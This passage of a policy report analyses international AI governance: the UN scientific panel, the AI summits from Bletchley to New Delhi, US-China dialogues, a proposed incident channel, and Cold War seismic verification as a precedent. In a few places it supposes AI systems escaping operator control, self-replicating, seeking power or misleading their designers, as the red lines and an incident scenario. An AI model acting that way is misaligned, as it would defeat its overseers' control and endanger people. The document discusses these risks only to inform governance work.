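Tucker and colleagues also think the panel put too much weight on frontier AI and catastrophe. This seems overstated, because the panel sets out its main evidence under eight headings, and most of them concern matters such as unequal access, languages, false information and human rights. Still, the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so each government can suspect that someone else's priorities won.

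The panel appears not to have answered the article directly, but the co-chairs' June remarks and the UN's *FAQ* settle whether states filter the text, one question that Tucker and colleagues left open. The United Nations says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and Bengio described a process in which only members signed off. It is less clear whether the panel will publish its methods, as Britain also asked.

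### What earns belief and what earns a signature

A government's vote for the panel is poor evidence that it believes the findings. The 117 states voted five months before any report existed, and the vote committed them to nothing. China could support the panel and gain credit with developing countries without limiting its later choices. Nominating someone to Bengio's advisory panel also carries little risk for a government, since the disclaimer keeps it from being held to the writers' conclusions.

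Serving "in a personal capacity" means little by itself. An American official may doubt that a scientist in Beijing can contradict the Chinese government, and a Chinese official may doubt the independence of someone paid by Google. Members could weaken both doubts by publishing a dissent, or supporting a finding, that their own government or employer plainly did not want. So far the panel has signed off unanimously, which gives outsiders no such evidence.

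Equal authorship is more valuable than an advisory role. If a minister in Beijing asks whether the warning about loss of control is an American invention, Chinese members of the UN panel can explain from experience how the panel reached it. An adviser who saw a late draft of someone else's text can vouch for less. The UN panel has the better design in this respect, and Bengio's other report could match it by recruiting writers from Chinese laboratories.

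Governments should also be able to object to text without being able to delete it. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies after it finishes a report, which does not require line-by-line approval. If the UN panel did the same, China could put its case for open models on the record, and the authors would have to answer it in public. A weak reply would damage the panel, so members would have reason to take the objection seriously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) made a compatible suggestion, that working groups release preliminary drafts.

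Refusing to give policy advice lets a government accept a finding without accepting someone else's policy, though it does not make the finding more accurate. This works only if the authors are strict about refusing. They could have listed the existing forums for talks without praising a UN one.

Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report for one of its main messages, that governments must act before the evidence is complete. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two assessments is not fully independent support for a claim. An official in Beijing or Washington who wants such support would do better to trace the claim to the original experiment and ask whether their own country's engineers can repeat it.

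The panel has time to make some of these changes, because its next annual report is for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. It could publish members' interests and the replies to reviewers without a new resolution. Neither step would remove the US government's objection to the UN's role. But American officials can use a finding without endorsing the body that published it, and they are more likely to do so if their own scientists can trace how the panel reached it.

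## Keeping the work going through follow-up meetings

Governments that sign a loosely worded declaration feel the most pressure to act on it at the next meeting, where others can ask what they have done since the last one. Two series of meetings have made this possible since Bletchley. The leaders' summits have grown much larger and moved away from safety. The network of institutes has kept its meetings small and technical, though it has dropped the word "safety" from its name.

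### The leaders' summits

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Mandate for the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Plan for the network of institutes; safety promises from companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | Refused | Signed | Platform for public-interest AI; observatories on AI and jobs; €109 billion of investment in France |
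| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Voluntary initiatives on access and skills; two company pledges; over $200 billion of expected investment in India |

The meetings changed direction in Paris. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* recounts that President Macron replaced the theme of safety with "action", which mostly meant getting people to use AI and invest in it. The signatories' statement dealt with access, jobs, energy and cooperation, though it still included "safe" in its list of adjectives for good AI. Specialists discussed loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events, but CSIS found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents.

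The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that pro-growth policies should come before safety, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and Britain's later choices are mixed evidence on that point. Britain signed the New Delhi text alongside the United States, even though that text does not address national security at all. In November 2026, however, Britain signed a safety declaration that the United States did not.

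In New Delhi the organisers got both rivals to sign by asking very little of them. The full text, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". The signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI and a playbook for training workers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. The signatories did recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that this closely matched the Trump administration's position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit. A Chinese official could therefore read the American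 signature as agreement with existing American policy, and neither side could learn much from the other's signature.

Companies promised somewhat more. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that leading developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages. The second pledge is directly relevant to safety because the network's joint tests had found weaker safeguards in several languages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a good sign" that any commitments were made at all.

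### How a series drifts

Each host names the summit and chooses its subject, so Britain's "Safety" Summit became France's "Action" Summit and India's "Impact" Summit. Hosting is expensive, and announcing investments is an obvious way to justify the cost to voters. The next two hosts are Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, has already picked international law as the focus in Geneva. That subject may prove useful, but it changes the summit's focus again.

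No one is permanently responsible for carrying unfinished business from one AI summit host to the next. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a series that still depends on informal rules and an "ad hoc secretariat". A promise made in Seoul can lapse because the officials organising the Paris summit have other things to do.

Governments also change. Joe Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but Donald Trump's refused to sign the Paris summit statement three weeks after taking office. A permanent office could not have prevented this, but it could have kept a public record of the previous administration's promises, so that the new one would have had to keep them or openly drop them.

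The last cause is the growth of the meetings. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. New Delhi had more than 500,000 visitors, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), though few of them can have had anything to do with the negotiations. The number of signatories matters more than attendance. If each signatory independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a demanding sentence, all 11 in Seoul would accept it 57% of the time, Bletchley's 29 about 23% of the time, and New Delhi's 88 only 1% of the time. Real governments object in blocs, so the actual decline is less steep, and a host can always go ahead without the objectors, as France did.

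The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, and New Delhi came a year after Paris. The Swiss government plans the Geneva summit for the first half of 2027, up to 16 months after New Delhi. The software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow between fivefold and sixteenfold in 16 months at the rates the UN scientific panel estimated.

### The network's own meetings

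The network of institutes launched at its own event in San Francisco in November 2024. Its later meetings in San Diego (December 2025) and Seoul (July 2026) took place alongside NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. This probably protects the work, because many of the relevant researchers already attend these conferences, the dates don't depend on any government, and the meetings don't have to end with an announcement for a president.

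In San Diego the members, still the same ten, adopted the new name and made Britain "Network Coordinator". The United States had already taken "safety" out of its own institute's name, so the change may have made it easier for American officials to stay, though neither the British nor the American government has said so. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the network's purpose to public trust, which it calls vital to the adoption of AI.

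The members now write more guidance and run fewer joint tests. In February 2026 UK AISI promised detailed guidance on good practice by the end of the year, and the members finished it five months later. Few promises in either series have specified both a product and a deadline, and this one also had a coordinator responsible for it.

The coordinator has drawbacks too. UK AISI already houses most of the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so an official in Beijing will see one British institute behind both the network and the report. UK AISI also described the role as Britain's "in 2026", which leaves it unclear who will coordinate in 2027. Rotating the role would spread the influence but could bring back the problem of each new host starting afresh.

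### The first UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 as a yearly forum for every member state. The day before the launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He also called worry about existential risk an "ideological fixation". No American official attended the launch. China supported the dialogue and warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

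The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 people from over 170 countries, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). This time the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Delegates spent one plenary on safe and trustworthy AI and the other three on opportunities, the divide between countries, and human rights and oversight.

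In the more than 1,500 written submissions before the session, only governments put help with AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so the ranking is a poor guide to world opinion, but it shows what the participating governments want from such meetings. Training also suits the organisers, because courses are popular, easy to count and unlikely to upset a rival.

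In the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some specialists thought the session gave developing countries their first real chance to shape the governance of AI, and others found it abstract. The specialists also noted that the UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments extend the dialogue, the panel could still be writing yearly reports after the meetings meant to discuss them have ended.

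### The Paris Call of November 2026

Leaders took up safety again outside the summit series. Macron had steered the 2025 summit towards investment, but on 9 November 2026 he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to discuss the risks of frontier models. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The signatories of the Paris Call commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository. These commitments come close to what a rival would need to check their work, but the signatories set no date, and each decides for itself what is sensitive. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and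 internal use. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker because it is qualified twice, by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and by "as appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign the Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The signatories recognise a role for the network of institutes in making evaluations comparable, yet only four of the network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) had signed by 10 November. The Call therefore does more to tie some leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to the network's work than to persuade a rival state.

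The published versions don't quite match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and adds that the statement is still open and "being updated". The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. The Canadian text omits "verification", which the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the urgent needs. A secretariat would at least keep one official copy.

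Britain may be able to raise AI with both rivals, the United States and China, through the G20, to which both belong. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and that Britain would seek progress on international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

### The Oxford Martin proposals

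Researchers have been proposing reforms to the summit series since before the Paris summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) credited its early successes to an unusual format, a regular schedule and concrete commitments, and urged governments to give the improvised series a more formal structure. In the July 2026 update, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues again argue for two tracks of participation, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings.

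AIGI, the Oxford Martin initiative behind both papers, explains that one track of the two-track model would deal only with high-stakes AI safety. The other track could keep growing. Ministers could then discuss skills and investment with everyone, while a smaller group worked on frontier models without needing wording acceptable to 88 signatories.

Someone would have to choose the members of the smaller group. If the United States and China were in it and most countries were not, many governments would see it as the club of wealthy nations that China warned about. Parmelin has urged smaller states to organise so that a few major powers do not run AI governance, so the next host may resist the idea. Leaders might also attend only the popular track. In Paris, the side events already gave safety specialists something like their own track, and it had little effect on what the leaders signed.

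A lasting secretariat would need money, a director and somewhere to be based. The US would probably object to basing it in the UN, and China would have reason to distrust one in London. Summit hosts would lose some control over the agenda, which is one of the main attractions of hosting. An organisation with permanent staff also tends to keep holding meetings whether or not they are useful. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and relying on the UN and other existing bodies.

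Summit hosts could get part of the benefit with a few officials rather than a new organisation. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, but its past, present and next chairs work together. Switzerland already plans to prepare the Geneva summit with the United Arab Emirates. If India joined them, the three could publish a list of every earlier promise and what each signatory had done about it. A rival state could use the list to judge the signatories.

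The technical meetings are the easiest of the four proposals to accept, mainly because the network already holds some. Those meetings leave out China, however, so the summit series could add to them by inviting Chinese laboratories. The 2025 paper's Chinese co-authors included Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Lu Chuanying, but none of the three co-wrote the 2026 update, which may make the proposals slightly harder to promote in Beijing.

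### Warning signs

Public documents often show when a series of meetings is losing its purpose. The clearest sign is that participants stop mentioning their own earlier work. The New Delhi signatories did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, or the network, which began at Seoul. Similarly, the G7 updated its reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention that process in their texts a month later.

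It is also a bad sign when only outsiders check whether promises were kept. A civil society group, not the hosts, tracked the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised in Seoul. It found that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). CSIS reports that none of the companies presented its framework at the summit and that they showed new products instead.

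It is worth watching for a gap between what participants discuss and what they sign. In New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome. Leaders had little chance to add these concerns. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated nine days before they met, is almost word for word the text they endorsed. Diplomats usually settle texts in advance, so an early draft is worrying only when new and serious concerns come up at the meeting and the text stays the same, as happened here.

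A network of technical bodies can also drift toward work that is easier to finish. The institutes have published no joint test as a network since July 2025, while their written guidance has grown. Writing down what they had learned was sensible, and good guidance may improve many more tests than the institutes could run themselves, but it does not require any member to give the others access to a model. The pause in joint testing will look like preparation if the members try out their planned guidance on AI agents together, on leading models from several countries, but more like a retreat if they produce only another document.

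## Keeping direct channels open between rivals

The summits and the network's meetings are poor places for American and Chinese officials to discuss an accident or a military scare, because either dozens of other governments are present or one of the two is absent. The two countries therefore also talk directly, although they share no research network. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than trust. Both governments worry that AI could push them into a war neither wants, and that terrorists or criminals could use it to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Distrust makes contact more useful, since a government that cannot ask its rival about a strange event will probably assume the worst.

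### Who can say what

Diplomats sort these contacts into "tracks" according to who takes part.

| Level | Who talks | What they can pass on | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials (Track 1) | Ministers, diplomats, military officers | Promises, warnings, formal proposals | Half-formed ideas, because the other side may treat any remark as an offer |
| Mixed groups (Track 1.5) | Private experts, with officials who attend in a personal capacity | Hints about what a government might accept | Commitments |
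| Unofficial dialogues (Track 2) | Scientists, scholars, former officials | New ideas, technical arguments, explanations of the debate at home | Commitments, or a reliable forecast of what their government will do |

Suppose an American wants the United States and China to warn each other before connecting AI systems to their missile defences. If a serving official proposed this, Chinese diplomats would ask what Washington wanted in return. If a retired general proposed it, a Chinese scholar could explain why the army would refuse, and the general could come back with a better version. Both governments could later adopt the idea or deny all knowledge of it, which Edelman calls "total deniability". However, nothing the experts agree on is binding.

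Senior officials also send messages through private visitors. In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met John Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's board, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang told them that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI. State media published the remarks the same night, so Wang was probably addressing Washington too. The message contained no specific proposal, which made it easy to send.

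### The government talks from Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one. In separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

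The Biden administration never held a second round. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, told Edelman that the meeting was "shambolic" because the two sides expected different agendas. Hass had left government long before the meeting, but the two accounts fit his explanation.

The leaders made more progress six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and both governments said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side accepted any way to verify this, and the wording leaves a large gap, because an AI system that sorts radar warnings could shape a president's decision even if a human gives the order. Still, both governments published the same commitment, which makes it hard for either to deny.

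Official talks resumed after President Trump and Xi agreed to them in Beijing in May 2026. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), that summit moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework". Hass thought the leaders had set themselves a deadline by planning to meet again in September. He advised officials to agree on an agenda before meeting.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade teams discussed AI just before the September summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The US team answered to Bessent and the Chinese team to Vice Premier He Lifeng, both far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva.

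The agreement was short. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight. The governments would hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

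Even in September, the two governments described the agreement differently. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", but the eight published items do not include this promise.

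### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

By October officials were discussing whether to make AI cooperation one of the results of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Describing the aims of the new dialogue on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If that happened, American and Chinese testers would have an official way to compare methods, which the network of institutes cannot give them while China is outside it.

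Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the two sides then gave different accounts.

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | The presidents agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |
| Safety in general | The military agreement includes "other safeguards", which he did not describe | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control |
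| Next step | A "very realistic" approach to the next summit | The two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" |

Xinhua's account says that Xi urged human control of AI, but does not say that Trump accepted it. Xi may have meant the phrase to cover weapons, and the omission of military AI does not prove that Bessent invented the agreement. But a Chinese officer could not learn of any new limit from the Chinese text.

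Bessent's own wording also shifted within one interview reported by AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first rule but perhaps not the other two. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen promise is broader than the one made in Lima, but it is a weaker public commitment.

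BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an unsigned article, reports that the presidents agreed on basic safety limits. This claim deserves caution because Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

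It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. No public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count a conversation there as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

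### The Brookings-Tsinghua talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began their dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, led the two teams. In paired essays the following year, they described discussing which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. The participants have also worked on a glossary of AI terms, because English and Chinese words that look equivalent can mean different things to an engineer or an officer.

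By 2026 Hass and Edelman were taking part for Brookings, and Edelman shared a stage at a UN conference in Geneva with a Tsinghua counterpart, Xiao Qian. Hass said progress over the seven years had been "very jagged", with several meetings seeming to achieve nothing before one moved things forward. Edelman found that the Chinese side shared American fears about AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also thought it significant that people in Beijing admitted the technology was moving faster than their government could.

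The talks are private, so outsiders have to take most of this on the participants' word. But they can see that the dialogue continued across three American administrations, including the period after August 2022, when Beijing suspended several military channels over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. A new official dialogue has no such record and depends much more on two presidents getting along.

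### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish what they agree on. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in 2023, and a small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the series. The scientists are mostly concerned with AI systems that escape human control, whereas the Brookings-Tsinghua group began with weapons and war.

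| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety; governments should require registration of the most capable models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and misleading its designers or regulators about these abilities |
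| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare together for AI emergencies; developers should demonstrate that powerful models are safe; scientists should develop independent ways to verify claims about AI |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give safety assurances before they deploy a model; states should agree on red lines that others can verify; funders should support systems that are safe by design |

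Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed several of the statements, as did Fu Ying and Xue Lan. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement. A signature commits only the signer, but it can help a rival judge whether concern is genuine. A Chinese official who suspects that "loss of control" is an American excuse for holding China back can ask Yao, who signed the warning and works in China.

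The signatories are not a fresh set of witnesses, however, because Bengio, Russell, Yao, Xue and Zhang also worked on the Singapore Consensus.

### Have any of these ideas reached governments?

The American and Chinese leaders' promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may not have come from the private talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, although the two teams had discussed military AI for five years before the leaders made it. The United States had already adopted the rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 an American arms control official publicly asked China and Russia to match it, so the idea could have reached Beijing through official channels. The private talks may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with the idea, but only a Chinese document or official could confirm that.

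The red lines are a weaker case. China's technical standard has similar warnings about deceptive and self-copying models, but it came out on 29 February 2024, about ten days before the scientists met in Beijing. Chinese regulators and the scientists were probably drawing on the same research.

The incident channel resembles the emergency planning that scientists proposed in Venice two years earlier. Other researchers had proposed similar arrangements, and diplomats have long used crisis lines, so the order of events is the only evidence that the Venice proposal influenced the channel.

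The influence of talks between Chinese and Western scientists is easier to trace through people than through ideas. Yao, Xue and Fu, who had spoken with Western scientists for years, became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association and brought that experience to its work. But Beijing may have wanted them for their standing in China, and would perhaps have chosen them without the talks.

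Brookings describes unofficial dialogues as important in shaping policy discussions, but Hass and Edelman name no policy that came out of theirs. Such talks are attractive partly because they are deniable, so a success might leave no trace, but a sceptic has no reason to assume there was one.

### Reasons to distrust the talks

Some critics think a government can use talks to look responsible while it builds whatever it likes. The trade boards that Washington and Beijing created in 2026 raise the same suspicion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls them "a management device" rather than a settlement. Yet there is little sign that AI talks have made either government hold back. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The greater danger is that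 a government will cite a dialogue as a reason to refuse anything firmer. A product with a set date, such as a published definition of an AI incident, would make that excuse harder to use.

Both sides can reasonably worry that the other will use talks to gather intelligence. Participants often brief their governments afterwards, and an experienced visitor can learn a lot from which questions make the other side uncomfortable. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. But private talks also depend on these briefings for their influence. Organisers can keep most of the benefit by leaving out scientists' work on unreleased models and sticking to subjects that rivals can safely share.

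The objection that governments ignore these experts is harder to answer, and it applies more to the American side. The leading Chinese participants have close ties to the state, while Hass and Edelman served under Obama, and Trump's science adviser has dismissed the Western scientists' main worry as an "ideological fixation". A Chinese official could learn what these Americans think and still misjudge Washington. Edelman concedes that unofficial talks can never claim more access than official ones, but he argues that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, so someone else has to have ideas ready when officials need them. That is a good reason to keep the talks going through changes of administration, but it doesn't justify treating the participants as messengers.

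### What an incident channel needs

The September agreement created a channel but did not set out how it would operate. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents, but public statements do not specify the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The governments first need a shared definition of an incident. An AI agent that breaks out of a laboratory in one country and attacks hospitals in the other would surely qualify. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to write scam messages probably should not, or the line would be busy all day. Beijing might want to include a foreign chatbot that spreads banned political material, and Washington would refuse. The two governments already attach different meanings to "strategic stability", as the Council on Foreign Relations points out,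 so they cannot rely on a phrase that merely sounds agreed. A workable first definition could be narrow:

> An AI system is acting outside its operator's control, or helping someone attack essential services, and people in the other country could suffer serious harm within days.

Each government also has to name an office that answers at any hour and has an engineer on call. It should name a post rather than a person, since the American AI institute lost two directors in a single year. The duty officer needs permission to reply without waiting for the country's leaders.

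Past crises show why that permission matters. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to get an answer from Chinese officials. The two militaries set up a telephone link in 2008. The equipment was working in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

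A deadline for answering alerts would help if the first reply didn't commit either side to anything. If a runaway agent controlled 100 computers and doubled that number every two hours, it would control 200 after two hours and 6,400 after 12. Each side could promise to acknowledge an alert within an hour, report within six hours whether it recognises the system, and leave questions of blame for later.

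The government receiving an alert must also be able to believe it. A denial carries little weight because a government can easily make one whether or not it is true. An admission that one's own model has escaped control is more credible, but governments will hesitate to make it. Alerts should therefore include details that the other side can check for itself, such as the addresses of the affected computers and a digital fingerprint of the software. Governments would be less reluctant to make admissions if neither could publish an alert without the other's consent.

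Finally, the two sides should practise using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), from a California security institute, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis happens. Twice a year, one government could send a mock alert at an inconvenient hour and time the reply. The drill would expose an unstaffed desk or a mistranslated term before it could do harm, though it couldn't show whether either side would be honest about a real accident. If the governments published the date and response time of each drill, outsiders would also know whether the channel still worked.

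## What Cold War rivals achieved through shared science

A government can believe a rival's warning more readily if it can check the warning against its own measurements. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over such measurements for about 30 years, starting with their first technical talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958. Underground explosions caused most of the trouble because their seismic waves can look like those from an earthquake.

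### An agreement that rested on one explosion

In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern-bloc countries met in Geneva and agreed that a worldwide network of stations could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They had seismic records of only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. That October the United States held more underground tests, and its seismologists concluded that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought.

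When the experts met again in late 1959, they disagreed along national lines, as the historian Barth describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Soviet scientists argued that the American seismograph distorted signals. No American criticised the instrument and no Soviet defended it. The Soviet team also wanted to exclude readings from two Californian stations that made an explosion look small. Each team then fitted its own formula for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons:

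American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, the formulas give seismic magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Strong earthquakes are rarer than weak ones, so the choice of formula changed how many earthquakes a monitoring system would have to rule out. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year and the Soviets 3,000. Each team's estimate suited its government, since the Soviet government wanted a quick ban and the American government insisted on strict controls. In 1963 the two governments and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

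The experts had agreed on a conclusion before they had enough data to support it. The new data also came only from American tests, which gave Soviet scientists an easy reason to doubt it.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that after another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce results. Sweden proposed a standing body instead, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The conference asked the group to design an international monitoring system, including its stations, data links and processing centres, but not to judge whether any state had cheated. As late as 1991, the group had not studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, the question that had divided the experts in 1959.

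Any member of the conference could send experts, and other states could ask to join. The participants came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact and countries outside both, such as Sweden, India and Egypt. According to Console's list, the Soviet Union missed the first session but joined soon afterwards. Ivan Pasechnik, who had led Soviet criticism of the American seismograph in 1959, was taking part by March 1978. Swedes chaired the group for all 20 years, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary. Five study groups, each with two leaders, prepared much of the work. According to a 1986 report to the Conference on Disarmament, three of them were led jointly by scientists from opposing alliances: Canada and East Germany, West Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Norway and Bulgaria.

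In 1978 the group proposed a network of more than 50 observatories that would exchange two kinds of data. "Level I" data were short summaries of each signal, including its arrival time and strength. "Level II" data, sent on request, were mainly waveforms, which are full recordings of ground motion. The group then tested its design in three worldwide trials.

| | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
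|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end, with 60 countries taking part |
| Data exchanged | Summaries | Summaries and waveforms | Continuous recordings from primary stations; recordings from the others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |
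| Main lesson | Equipment and standards needed more work | One centre should process the data | The whole system could run for years |

Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so the scientists could find faults in one another's stations and procedures without accusing any government of a secret test.

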